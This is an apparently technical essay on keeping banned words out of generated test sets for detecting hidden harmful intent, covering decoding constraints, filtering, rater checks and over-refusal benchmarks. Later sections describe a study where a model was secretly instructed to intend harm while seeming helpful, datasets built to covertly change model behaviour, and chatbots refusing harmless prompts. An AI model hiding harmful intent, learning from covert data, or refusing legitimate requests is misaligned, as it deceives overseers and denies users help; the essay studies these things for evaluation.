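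Even with the leaks removed, a detector could score well by recognising five closely related questions written by Mistral, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. This looks like a bigger problem than the leaks. Of the 149 harmless sets, 139 came from a collection of general chatbot conversations published by Scale AI, so they differ from the deceptive sets in subject and author, and their questions need not all concern one narrow task. To check whether the detector relies on these differences, the researchers could put a harmless task such as "build a lighthouse" into their prompt templates and count how many of the resulting sets it flags.

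### Patents that named their category

The best evidence that a classifier can do well without such a shortcut comes from a study of patents. Yousefiramandi and Cooney wanted to sort patents for assistive technology into 64 categories but had only 165 real training examples. They put the category names in prompts to six open models, each of which wrote between about 22,000 and 28,000 extra documents. Depending on the model, 79% to 91% of the generated documents contained at least one category name, compared with 50% of the real patents, even though the generated documents were 40% to 70% shorter.

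The extra documents raised the F1 score of BERT-for-Patents, a classifier pretrained on patents, from 0.120 to 0.702. To test whether the classifier relied only on the category names, the researchers replaced every name and its common plurals with a placeholder in both the training and test texts, then retrained the classifier.

| Training data | F1 with names visible | F1 with names masked |
|---|---|---|
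| 165 real patents | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Real and generated patents | 0.702 | 0.654 |
| Gain from generated patents | 0.582 | 0.545 |

About 94% of the gain survived. Three other checks point the same way:

- The categories whose names the generators overused most were not the ones that improved most. The correlation was between −0.14 and 0.09 for every generator.
- Dropping the six broadest categories, such as "Hearing" and "Vision", from the score left 96% to 97% of the gain, measured here by the average F1 per category.
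- When the researchers generated new documents from prompts without the category names, the score fell from 0.693 to 0.593. That preserves about 83% of the improvement over real patents alone. (The paper's figure of 86% is the ratio of the two scores.) The prompts still contained example patents, which could mention the names.

The result is convincing for the total gain, but most of that gain had little to do with what the generators wrote. Copying the 165 real patents until the training set was equally large gave a score of 0.678. The generated text added only 0.024 to that, and masking the category names lowered the score by 0.048. The copied patents were not tested with the names masked, so the names could still explain the small additional gain with the generated text.

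The evidence is also weaker for a second classifier, ModernBERT. Generated patents raised its score from 0.314 to 0.622. With documents from prompts without the names, it first scored 0.029, which Yousefiramandi and Cooney traced largely to a numerical fault. Once they avoided the fault, it scored 0.417, so the gain was only a third of the original. They suggest that the new documents differed from the old ones in other ways, which is possible, but they don't report a masking test for ModernBERT that would settle it.

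Half of the real patents name a category, so the name is a legitimate clue that a classifier will also find in practice. A detector of hidden intent, by contrast, has to work on people who avoid the obvious word. It may also have fewer other clues to use, whereas a patent for a hearing aid contains many technical terms that identify it without the category's name.

### When a leak changes the conclusion

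A leak has to change how the system responds before it can distort a score. If ℓ is the share of test items that leak, and a filter catches a share L of the leaked items and a share C of the clean ones, then

$$\text{score}=\ell L+(1-\ell)C,\qquad \text{score}-C=\ell\,(L-C)$$

The filter's score is higher than its catch rate on clean items by the leak rate times the difference between L and C, its catch rates on leaked and clean items. A leak rate of 5% can therefore add at most five percentage points, and adds nothing if the filter catches leaked and clean items equally often. The same calculation applies to the refusal rate of a chatbot that should refuse harmful requests, so leaks will usually make the chatbot look safer.

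Even moderate leak rates can mislead someone who uses the test to choose between systems. Suppose a word filter catches every question that says "lighthouse" and 30% of the disguised ones, while a filter that judges meaning catches 60% of both kinds. Apart from zero, the leak rates below are those of the George Mason templates and their overall average.

| Leak rate | Word filter | Meaning filter |
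|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 60% |
| 5.3% | 34% | 60% |
| 21.7% | 45% | 60% |
| 50% | 65% | 60% |

At a leak rate of 50%, the word filter ranks first, although it misses most of the disguised questions. At 21.7%, the ranking is still right, but the gap has shrunk by half. Leakage can also distort comparisons of one system's scores on two test sets. A filter may seem to have improved only because the newer set came from a generator that leaks more.

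A word in the training data predicts the label only if it appears more often in one class than in the other, so "lighthouse" stops predicting the label if enough harmless examples also contain it. Sabadin and colleagues use this to explain an older result for four hate-speech detectors, which handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. The detectors' training data probably contained plenty of harmless swearing and very few reclaimed slurs.

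Leaks also do little damage when a test is meant to represent all harmful requests, since some people do use the obvious word. Such a test still needs a realistic share of explicit requests, which a generator's accidental leak rate is unlikely to match. Reporting scores for leaked and clean items separately lets readers combine them in the proportion they think is realistic.

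## Ways to keep banned words out

The easiest way to keep a word out of a test set is to tell the generator not to use it. If too many leaks remain, the designer can reword the prompt, constrain the generator's word choice, discard items that contain the word, or ask people to write the items.

### Rewording the prompt

A prompt can describe what the designer wants instead of naming what to avoid. For example, "Write questions about the masonry, the lens and the winter supplies of a crew on a reef" doesn't mention the lighthouse, which should make the banned word less likely to appear. The designer has to know the subject well enough to list its parts, and the questions will probably cover little beyond that list.

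Another option is to show the generator examples. For ToxiGen, Hartvigsen and colleagues gave GPT-3 a hyphenated list of five sentences that ended with an empty hyphen, so that the model would add a sixth sentence of the same kind. Each prompt drew its five sentences at random from one of 26 pools, one toxic and one benign for each of 13 minority groups. The researchers started each pool with a few sentences written by people, ran the model, and added its best responses. For a lighthouse set, the examples could be five indirect questions, and the prompt would not need to name the subject.

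The finished dataset has 274,186 statements, and 98.2% of them contain no word from a public list of profanities and slurs. The listed words are more common in the toxic half. Averaged over the 13 groups, about 3.2% of toxic statements contain one, compared with 0.5% of benign statements. In the worst group, 6.1% of toxic statements do. Although the listed words are rare, a classifier trained on this data could still learn that they indicate toxicity.

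Examples are less reliable at keeping the generator on its subject. In a check of about 9,000 statements, at least one annotator saw a reference to the intended group in only 70% of those written by plain prompting. Only 58% of the statements written from toxic examples were toxic. A generator continuing a list of lighthouse questions may also drift towards harbours or masonry, and someone has to find the off-topic questions.

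### Letting a classifier weigh in

Hartvigsen and colleagues wrote about 14,000 of the statements with a method called ALICE, which lets a toxicity classifier influence each word as the generator writes. Every possible next word gets a score that combines two probabilities:

$$\text{score}=\lambda_L\log p_{\text{LM}}+\lambda_C\log p_{\text{CLF}}$$

Here p_LM is the generator's probability for the word, and p_CLF is the classifier's probability for the class the researchers want, given the text so far plus that word. To get toxic statements that look harmless, the researchers used toxic examples and rewarded words that led the classifier to label the text "benign". Both weights were 0.5, so the ranking depends on the square root of the product of the two probabilities. The method keeps the ten best partial sentences at each step.

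Suppose a generator has written "How tall must a", and a classifier estimates how likely a text is to be about something other than lighthouses.

| Next word | Generator's probability | Classifier's probability of "not about lighthouses" | Square root of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| tower | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

"Tower" has the higher score here, but the classifier doesn't rule out any word. If the generator gave "lighthouse" a probability of 0.97 and "tower" 0.01, their scores would be 0.22 and 0.08, and the banned word "lighthouse" would appear. The method is therefore weakest when the context most strongly favors the banned word.

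Of the ALICE statements, 99.7% contain no listed word, compared with 98.1% of the rest. The classifier may not account for the whole difference, because ALICE also stopped the model from reusing most tokens in the examples.

ALICE's classifier can weaken the content along with the wording. When Hartvigsen and colleagues gave ALICE and plain prompting the same 62 toxic prompts, annotators judged 25 of the ALICE outputs toxic, compared with 42 of the plain outputs. They found the opposite in a larger check, with 67% toxic for ALICE and 58% for plain prompting. But the two methods did not have matching prompts there, so I trust the smaller comparison more on this point.

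A lighthouse classifier would have a similar problem, since it would penalise a good clue for the same reason as the name.

### Blocking words during generation

Constrained decoding can rule a word out completely. Before the generator picks each token, a program sets the scores of the banned tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. The other tokens share out what the banned ones have lost. If the banned tokens had a combined probability of B, every other token's probability becomes

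$$p'=\frac{p}{1-B}$$

If a model gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.60 and "tower" 0.20 after "How tall must a", banning "lighthouse" multiplies the probability of every other word by 2.5, so "tower" rises to 0.50. If the banned word's probability is 0.90, the factor is 10. The most likely replacement is therefore the unlisted word that already had the highest probability, which is often a synonym or a giveaway.

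Choosing which tokens to block for a banned word is difficult. A model may store "lighthouse" as one token or build it from "light" and "house", and it may have separate tokens for the capitalised word and for the word after a space. If only one of these forms is blocked, the model can still write the word using the others.

One of the two solutions Candussio and colleagues tried in their Taboo games was a stem ban. It lists the stems and dictionary forms of the forbidden words in advance, then blocks every token that is the beginning of a listed form or starts with one. For "lighthouse", such a rule would block "light" and even "li", along with any harmless word the model builds from those tokens. The stem ban blocked an average of 469 of the model's 262,145 tokens per card, but it blocked 2,171 on the card with the phrase "per la miseria".

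Another solution, backtracking, lets the model write freely until it completes a word, then a program compares that word's stem with the forbidden ones. If the model writes a forbidden word such as "lighthouse", the program returns to the word's first token, "light", blocks it at that position only, and lets the model choose again. The model can still write "light" elsewhere, but it has to repeat some work.

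Both solutions act late. When the block takes effect, the generator has already written "How tall must a" and has to finish the question without the banned word it was about to use.

### What a library such as Outlines enforces

Outlines, the library that Kumar and Cummings used, also blocks tokens, but only those that would break a pattern supplied by the designer. A pattern for a question set might require a number, a full stop, some text and a question mark, five times over. "How tall must a lighthouse be?" could be one of those five questions. Outlines doesn't block a banned word unless the pattern excludes it, which could explain the leaks in Kumar and Cummings's sets.

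A pattern can exclude a word. To exclude "lighthouse", the program only has to track how many letters of the word the latest text matches, from zero to nine, and block any token that would complete the word. If the model has written "lightho", seven letters match, so the program blocks "use" but allows "us", which brings the count to nine. It then blocks "e". This works however the model splits the word into tokens.

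The generator may still produce "lighthous" or "light house", which readers will still understand. "Lighthouse" with a capital letter also gets through unless the pattern covers it. Before generation, a designer can test the pattern on a few sentences that contain the banned word in different forms, because the library will allow any form the pattern accepts.

### Five conditions on 194 Taboo cards

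Candussio and colleagues tested all their methods on the same 194 Italian cards. Besides prompting and the two kinds of block, they tried feature steering on Gemma. This uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal state into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. They gave Gemma the sentence "The forbidden word is X" for each forbidden word and noted which feature responded most strongly. While Gemma wrote its description, they pushed its internal state away from the average direction of those features. The prompt in this condition did not mention the forbidden words.

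The table gives the share of descriptions that followed the rules. The number in brackets is the share that revealed the target word itself, which also counts as a failure.

| Condition | Gemma-3-4b | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% (1.5%) | 24.7% (12.9%) | 34.0% (4.1%) |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% (1.5%) | 72.2% (3.1%) | 97.4% (2.1%) |
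| Stem ban | 98.5% (1.5%) | 82.5% (17.5%) | 92.3% (7.7%) |
| Backtracking | 96.4% (3.6%) | 82.0% (17.5%) | 87.1% (12.4%) |
| Feature steering | 55.7% (1.0%) | not tested | not tested |

With reasoning switched on, gpt-oss did better with an ordinary instruction than with either block. The blocks kept out the listed words, and the stem ban also kept out related forms in all three versions. They failed because the models wrote the target word, which wasn't on any list. Candussio and colleagues had deliberately not told the models to avoid it, to see how often they would make this mistake.

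One possible reason, based on the formula for blocked tokens, is that blocking a word passes its probability to the remaining ones. If a description of a lighthouse can't use "tower" or "lamp", "lighthouse" becomes more likely. The instruction may also have done more than ban the listed words, by making it clear that the task was a guessing game. Without reasoning, gpt-oss gave away the target in 12.9% of descriptions without a ban, but in only 3.1% when the prompt listed the forbidden words.

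A designer can fix this failure by adding the target word to the list, but the generator then uses the next most telling word instead. The designer can find these substitutes by reading a sample of blocked output.

The results table also shows verbatim forbidden words in 1.0% of the reasoning model's outputs under prompting, although the paper's text reports none. In the same share of cases, two of 194, the model ran out of reasoning budget before producing a description. The words may come from unfinished reasoning, which is another reason to check only finished items.

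Feature steering cut Gemma's verbatim uses from 52.1% to 31.4%, far less than the instruction did. It also suits test sets poorly, because the banned word there usually names the target concept, whereas in Taboo the forbidden words are related to the target. Steering the model away from the concept of a lighthouse, for example, would remove the subject the questions are meant to hint at.

Blocking and steering also damaged some of the text. Human readers found that 6% of the blocked descriptions and 45% of the steered ones shifted into another language, while the prompted ones stayed in Italian. An English word list would miss "faro", the Italian word for lighthouse. With the tokens for semolina blocked, Gemma described it as a small, salty drop of liquid, like a tear.

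Even so, people guessed the target from 24 of the 63 blocked descriptions (38.1%) and 15 of the 64 prompted ones (23.4%). Candussio and colleagues suggest that a block forces the model to paraphrase more precisely, whereas an instruction makes its descriptions cautious and vague. The evidence for this is thin, because chance could produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. Some of the blocked descriptions may also have contained the answer. At the average rate in the table, about six of the 63 would have, and leaving out six correct guesses would lower the 38.1% to 32%.

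### Filtering and writing replacements

A designer can also let the generator leak, throw out the sets that contain a banned word, and generate more. If a share ℓ of sets leak, N clean sets require on average

$$\text{drafts}=\frac{N}{1-\ell}$$

Luck matters too, so it is sensible to plan for somewhat more. These are the numbers for 100 clean sets at the leak rates of the George Mason study:

| Leak rate | Drafts needed on average | Drafts for a 95% chance of 100 clean sets |
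|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 106 | 110 |
| 21.7% | 128 | 138 |
| 50% | 200 | 224 |

Even 224 drafts cost very little with a small model. The cost rises when a few subjects leak far more than the others and each subject needs its own quota. Suppose a designer wants 50 sets about windmills, which leak 5% of the time, and 50 about lighthouses, which leak 95% of the time. The average leak rate is 50%, but the designer needs about 53 drafts for the windmills and 1,000 for the lighthouses.

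Replacing only the question that contains a banned word requires fewer drafts than replacing the whole set of five. At a leak rate of 4.8% per question, 500 clean questions take about 525 drafts, compared with about 640 when replacing whole sets at a leak rate of 21.7% per set. But the replacement has to fit the other four questions, and the generator may have written some of those with the banned word already in its context. A generator that always picks its most probable token will also return the same question every time, so the designer has to add some randomness or change the prompt.

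A filter can exclude only the banned words it can detect. If 21.7% of drafts contain a banned word and the filter misses one in ten of those drafts, 2.7% of the drafts that pass will still contain one.

Filtering also changes which items end up in the test. The George Mason template with the 50% leak rate produced 22 of the 60 generated sets (37%), but only 11 of the 47 adherent ones (23%). Generating replacements until each template has a fixed number of adherent sets would restore the balance between templates, but not between the kinds of question within each one.

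Suppose half of a generator's questions are direct, like "How tall must a lighthouse be?", and half are indirect. If 40% of the direct questions and 5% of the indirect ones leak a banned word, filtering reduces the direct share from 50% to 39%. Blocking banned words during generation keeps that share closer to 50%, but many of the direct questions will use "tower" instead of "lighthouse". The filtered set will therefore tend to be more obscure than the blocked set, even though neither contains a banned word.

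### Instructions and filters with the same word lists

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used the same lists of forbidden keywords both ways. They built small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, for example by making it answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The data was not supposed to reveal the behaviour, so each behaviour had a list of 7 to 45 forbidden strings, such as "Victorian". The list for drunk driving also included everyday words such as "car", "road" and "beer", to keep the data well away from the subject.

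One of the four methods relied only on instructing the language models that planned and wrote the data never to use the listed strings, and it removed no rows. The other three searched for the keywords as whole words, ignoring case. Two of these removed any row that contained a keyword. The third trained its generator by reinforcement learning and gave a text with a forbidden keyword the same reward as a text the program could not read.

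The downside of filtering is clearest in a method where a model answered 51,991 everyday prompts while instructed to hold the behaviour in question. After the keyword filter, a second model rated each remaining answer three times for any trace of the behaviour. In most cases, the researchers kept only answers with an average rating of zero. They ran the method once with a request for very short answers and once without.

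| Behaviour | Short answers kept | Answers without a length request kept |
|---|---|---|
| Siding with a superior alien civilisation | 49,049 (94%) | 42,865 (82%) |
| Encouraging drunk driving | 38,383 (74%) | 9,233 (18%) |
| Living in the nineteenth century | 32,634 (63%) | 5,050 (10%) |
| Threatening the user | 19,517 (38%) | 251 (0.5%) |

These figures combine the two filters, so we can't tell how many answers the keywords alone removed, but they show that a strict check for hints can discard most answers. In the worst case, only one answer in about 207 passed, even though Ye and colleagues had relaxed the rating threshold for it. Short answers passed more often for every behaviour, presumably because they have less room for a keyword or a hint.

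A small pool of surviving answers also leads to repetition across datasets. Ye and colleagues drew 256 datasets of 150 answers from each pool. Two datasets from a pool of 251 would share about 60% of their answers (150/251), compared with 0.3% for a pool of 42,865. Across all behaviours, the datasets without a length request shared an average of 17% of their rows. The overlap was below 0.5% for the instruction-only method.

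The instruction-only method avoided this loss but did not remove rows that broke the rule, so listed words may remain in its datasets. The collection is public, so anyone could search it for the listed keywords and count them. Ye and colleagues wanted data with no sign of the subject, but a designer of implicit test prompts needs some sign of it, so their second filter would remove many good test items.

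### Asking people to write the items

People can write implicit prompts themselves, but they don't reliably avoid explicit words either. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) ran a public competition to find innocent-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Participants typed a prompt, looked at up to 12 pictures from several models, and submitted any harmful result. Five professional raters judged each submission, which earned points for every rater who found the prompt safe and the picture unsafe.

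Despite that incentive, fewer than three of the five raters judged the prompt safe in 47.6% of cases. Participants marked 24% of their own submissions as using sensitive terms. Neither figure measures the leak rate, because the competition had no list of banned words and a prompt can seem unsafe without containing an explicit word. An automatic text classifier had passed about two-thirds of the prompts that the raters didn't consider safe, so it could not have replaced the raters.

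The work was also slow. Between July and October 2023, 214 people tried the system, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures. The raters spent about five minutes on each example, or more than 600 hours in total. One participant contributed about 37% of the submissions, so Quaye and colleagues analyzed only a random sample of that person's work.

The competition produced ideas that its organisers had not listed. More than half of the submissions used no specific strategy or one outside the given categories. Looking closer, the researchers found participants using negation, which image generators tend to ignore, and phrases with a hidden meaning in a particular culture. A language model working from a designer's prompt is less likely to go beyond the designer's ideas.

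People also make fewer mistakes when they have time. In the Taboo study, seven of 39 spontaneous human descriptions broke the strict rule against related words, but only one of 40 carefully written ones did. Human writers therefore need the same automatic check as a model, and preferably no time limit.

### Choosing a method

An instruction followed by a filter is probably the best combination for most test sets. The instruction should list the target word and its close forms, and the filter should compare dictionary forms as well as exact words. The designer should replace rejected drafts separately for each template and subject, and publish the leak rate before filtering so that others can see how strongly the filter selected among drafts. Blocking words during generation makes more sense when too many drafts leak for replacement to be practical.

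| Method | Cost | What it guarantees | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the prompt | Almost nothing | Nothing | The generator uses a banned word or a close form anyway |
| Examples in the prompt | Somebody has to find or write them | Nothing | Items drift away from the subject |
| Classifier during generation | A suitable classifier and access to the generator's probabilities | Nothing | The aim fades along with the words |
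| Stem ban | Access to the generator's probabilities | No token that belongs to a listed stem | It blocks harmless words and favours unlisted giveaways |
| Backtracking | The same access, plus repeated work | No completed word that matches a listed stem | Sentences become awkward and unlisted giveaways more likely |
| Enforced pattern | Writing and testing the pattern | Only what the pattern states | The pattern covers the format but not the word |
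| Feature steering | Access to the model's internal state and a trained autoencoder | Nothing | Banned words remain, and the text loses its subject or changes language |
| Filter and replacements | 28% more drafts at a leak rate of 21.7% | No word that the check can recognise | Direct questions and difficult subjects become rarer |
| Human writers | Hundreds of hours for about 1,500 items | Nothing without a separate check | Some prompts are explicit, and a few people write most of them |

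## Testing whether a word-free set still measures hidden intent

A set of questions can contain no banned word and still fail as a test of hidden intent. Removing the word may also have removed the intent. If five questions about granite, glass and winter supplies are too vague for anyone to connect with a lighthouse, a filter is right to let them through, but the test will count this as a miss and make a good filter look bad. Or the intent may remain, but a filter can catch the set using some other cue, perhaps because the generator begins all its disguised questions in the same way. The test will then give a high score to a filter that can't detect the intent.

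### Raters who know the aim

The simplest way to check that each set as a whole still serves the hidden aim is to tell raters the aim and ask them. But raters who expect a plan to build a lighthouse will tend to see one. The designer can measure this bias by mixing in sets about something else, such as harbours, without telling the raters which are which. If raters see a lighthouse plan in 90% of the real sets and 10% of the harbour sets, the real sets still serve the aim. If the figures are 90% and 60%, the raters are mostly seeing what they expected.

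Raters also need to know the subject. A rater who doesn't know that builders of reef lighthouses cut their stones to interlock won't see why a question about it matters. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tried using human workers to label the prompts in *OR-Bench*, a test of whether chatbots refuse harmless requests. The labels got worse, which they attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge.

The designer should report how often raters agree, but a raw percentage can mislead when nearly every answer is the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

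$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) had pairs of models judge whether other models had complied with requests. On 36 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the two judges agreed 86.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.21. Solving for p_e gives 0.82, so most of that agreement would be expected by chance.

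### What word counts can still find

A classifier that sees only word counts is too simple to work out what anyone is planning, so if it can separate the harmful items from the harmless ones, cues remain. Naive Bayes, a common choice, adds up the evidence from each word:

$$\log\text{odds}=\log\frac{N_h}{N_0}+\sum_w n_w\log\frac{P(w\mid\text{hidden aim})}{P(w\mid\text{harmless})}$$

N_h and N_0 are the numbers of training items with and without the hidden aim, and n_w is the number of times word w occurs in the new item. If "crew" makes up 0.6% of the words in disguised lighthouse questions and 0.1% in harmless ones, each occurrence of "crew" multiplies the odds of a hidden aim by six.

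The meaning of a high score depends on the harmless items used for comparison. If they are random chatbot questions, words like "granite" and "reef" would be enough to produce a high score, which would show only that the lighthouse questions share a subject. A fairer comparison uses harmless questions on the same subject, written by the same generator from a similar prompt but for another purpose, such as a school project on coastal history.

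Testing the classifier on subjects absent from its training data also helps. If it was trained on questions about lighthouses and windmills but also recognises disguised questions about bridges, it has probably learned the generator's style, much as the probes studied by Wang and colleagues had learned the benchmarks' phrasing.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) gives an example of a cue that remained after word filtering. Amram told Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a small open model, that it loved owls, and had it answer everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after a cashier gives too much change. A word filter deleted every answer that mentioned animals or nature. Of the answers written with the owl instruction, 56% used the first person, compared with 4% of those written without it. With equal numbers of each, checking only for "I" would classify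 76% of the answers correctly.

Even a good set needs clues, so its word-count score can be above chance. Comparing that score with the accuracy of informed people on the same items is more useful than comparing it with chance. If word counts classify 60% of items correctly and people classify 90%, most of the set can't be solved by vocabulary alone. If both reach 90%, a filter could pass the test using word counts alone.

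### Guessing the subject

Another check is to have readers who don't know the target concept guess it, as in the game Taboo. One group sees single questions and another sees whole sets of five. In a good set, few people can guess the concept from a single question, but many can from all five.

Some improvement is inevitable, because five questions give a reader five chances to find a telling one. If a share gᵢ of readers guess the subject from question i alone, and these chances are independent, the expected share for the whole set is

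$$G=1-\prod_{i=1}^{5}(1-g_i)$$

Suppose that five questions, each read alone, lead 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 20% of readers to guess "lighthouse". Then G is about 42%. If 75% of the readers of the whole set guess it, the clues work together. If only 40% do, the set is just a collection of separate hints. If 70% guess it from one question alone, that question contains a giveaway and needs replacing.

A language model can do the guessing more cheaply, but a list of options can bias its choices. Amram gave GPT-4.1 six possible hidden instructions to choose from, one of which was no instruction. It favoured that option for 91% of the answers, and its accuracy stayed at chance. A failure like this is weak evidence about whether the text contains clues.

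### Crossing the word with the aim

None of these checks measures how much a particular filter relies on the banned word. The designer can measure this by varying the word and the aim separately. For example, a filter might be meant to stop people who secretly plan to build a lighthouse, with "lighthouse" as the alarming word.

| | Contains "lighthouse" | Does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim present | How thick must the walls of a lighthouse on a reef be? | How thick must the walls of a granite tower on a reef be? |
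| Hidden aim absent | Who painted the lighthouse on this postcard? | Who painted the harbour on this postcard? |

The questions in each row differ only in the word or phrase that names the structure. In a test with sets of five questions, the other four would stay the same across a row and establish whether there is an aim.

Let f be the share of items that the filter flags in each cell, with A for the aim, W for the word and 0 for neither. The average effects of the word and the aim are

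$$E_{\text{word}}=\frac{(f_{AW}-f_A)+(f_W-f_0)}{2},\qquad E_{\text{aim}}=\frac{(f_{AW}-f_W)+(f_A-f_0)}{2}$$

These are invented results for three filters:

| Share flagged | Word filter | Meaning filter | Filter that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim and word | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Aim only | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| Word only | 85% | 15% | 15% |
| Neither | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| **Effect of the word** | 80 points | 10 points | 40 points |
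| **Effect of the aim** | 10 points | 75 points | 45 points |

A test with only explicit harmful items and plain harmless ones would show almost no difference between the filters, since all three flag 5% of the harmless items and at least 90% of the harmful ones. Adding harmless items that contain the word exposes the word filter, but only word-free items with a hidden aim separate the other two, at 80% against 20%. For the last filter, the word adds 70 points when the aim is present and only 10 when it is absent. The average effects hide this difference, so the four original rates should always accompany them.

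With 100 independent items per cell, the margin of error for either effect is at most about 10 points.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions that sound alarming, 25 for each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in killing a Python process, and another asks about violence in video games. They then changed each question as little as possible to make it unsafe, which gave 200 counterparts because some match two harmless questions. XSTest therefore covers alarming words both with and without harmful intent, though a few of its types depend more on a sensitive topic than on one word.

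When the unsafe and harmless halves of a test set both contain alarming words, comparing their refusal rates shows the effect of intent. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model trained to give a fixed refusal to unsafe requests refused 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones. Alarming words that both halves share can't explain this difference of 66.8 percentage points.

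Röttger and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 refused harmless questions because of lexical overfitting, which means reacting to a word regardless of its context. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested this more directly, using five versions of a training set with 256 harmful queries. In each version, only the responses to queries containing one chosen word, such as "steal" or "money", included a refusal statement. Models trained this way complied less often with harmless queries containing the chosen word, and about as often as before with other harmless queries. The experiment doesn't show how much today's chatbots react to single words.

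Word matching can also distort the scoring. Röttger and colleagues counted replies that began with phrases like "I'm sorry" as refusals, which misclassified a reply in which GPT-4 offered condolences for a dead hamster and then answered the question.

OR-Bench is much larger, and language models wrote it. For each of ten categories, Mixtral 8x7B generated 2,000 harmful prompts and rewrote each one as five harmless prompts that a chatbot might still refuse. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were safe, which left 80,000. A hard subset contains about 1,000 of these that several of the largest or newest models of the time had refused. OR-Bench also includes 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.

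The rewriting instruction banned explicit safety terms like "legal" or "safe" because Mixtral had overused them. Yet one of the sample prompts that Cui and colleagues published contains an exact leak, "in a legal and authorized manner", and another contains the derived forms "safely" and "legally". These leaked words make a prompt sound more innocent, so they could help a chatbot recognise the harmless prompts.

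The labels aren't perfect either. In a comparison with known labels, the voting models accepted 96% of safe prompts but also 16% of toxic ones. If 10% of the drafts were toxic, which Cui and colleagues consider an upper limit, the toxic share after the vote would be

$$\frac{0.10\times0.16}{0.90\times0.96+0.10\times0.16}\approx1.8\%$$

An error rate of 1.8% across 80,000 prompts means more than 1,400 mistakes, which is more than the number of prompts in the entire hard subset. Chatbots presumably refuse truly harmful prompts more often, so selecting refused prompts for the hard subset may have concentrated the mistakes there. A manual check seems sensible, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 manually filtered OR-Bench prompts.

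The latest results for both tests come from Jordan, who ran them in August 2026 on six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, but 6.2% to 32.8% of OR-Bench's hard subset. For Opus 5, a separate classifier run by the provider blocked another 17.4% of that subset, so the measured refusal rate depends on whether a test covers the model alone or the whole service.

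XSTest has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes current models. This may partly explain why *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that its own newer test of needless refusals agreed strongly with OR-Bench but had a weak negative correlation with XSTest (τ = −0.163). But the higher refusal rates on OR-Bench don't prove that chatbots are reacting to alarming words. Its prompts are close to the line between safe and unsafe, some contain no alarming words, and a few may be harmful. To isolate the effect of alarming words, someone would have to replace them in the same prompts and test again.

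Harmless prompts are also necessary because a chatbot can do well on a word-free harmful set just by being cautious about everything. In SSP-Bench, the models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.836).

### Answers that passed two word filters and a judge

The owl-loving answers still contained a fairly obvious cue. In the main part of the same study, from October 2026, Amram looked for a much fainter one. The instruction now told Olmo that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to do so, so it should act helpful, harmless and honest. Olmo answered 300 dilemmas four times each.

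The first word filter removed answers that mentioned animals, nature or trains, which Amram needed for other comparisons. The second removed words such as "harm", "secret" and "revenge". An Olmo judge then rejected any answer that seemed harmful or differed noticeably from an ordinary assistant's reply.

| Answers | With the secret instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,200 | 1,200 |
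| Left after the first word filter | 1,179 | 1,189 |
| Left after the second word filter and the judge | 1,035 | 1,032 |

Amram read many of the surviving answers and found it very hard to see any secret intention in them. To look for a trace, Amram used Olmo's base model, the version before its training as an assistant. This model calculated how probable each answer was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant, and again after a neutral description. The score is the difference in log-probability, added up over k answers:

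$$\Lambda^{(k)}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\log P(x_i\mid\text{secretly harmful})-\log P(x_i\mid\text{neutral})\right]$$

The AUC is the chance that a group of answers written with the secret instruction scores higher than a group written without it, so 0.5 is guessing. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped and independent, the AUC for k answers follows from the AUC for one, with Φ as the normal distribution function:

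$$\text{AUC}_k\approx\Phi\left(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\right)$$

| Answers scored together | Measured AUC | AUC from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

A trace that is barely detectable in one answer is therefore clear across 30. Prompted classifiers failed even with 30 answers, although they were shown both instructions and asked which one had produced the answers. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and Olmo itself scored 0.36. When Olmo was used to calculate an answer's probability under the real instructions, rather than asked to pick one, it scored 0.97 from a single answer.

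The base model may have partly detected the presence of an instruction, regardless of its content. A vague description of an assistant with "a hidden intention" separated the secretly harmful answers just as well (AUC 0.95), but it also separated the owl-loving answers (1.00), whose instruction contained no secret. However, what the base model detected does depend somewhat on the instruction's aim, because it also distinguished secret harm from a secret wish to be the user's closest friend (0.88, from 30 answers).

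These answers contain no harmful request, so they are not implicit prompts. In situations where harm would have been easy, the model was no more harmful with the secret instruction than without it. The study also used only models of about seven billion parameters, and the judge came from the same family as the generator. The study matters for test sets because it shows that word filters and a judge can all miss a difference that another method finds. A designer who has used only those checks can't call a set cue-free. A more accurate description would state which detectors failed to separate the items and how many items they were given at once.

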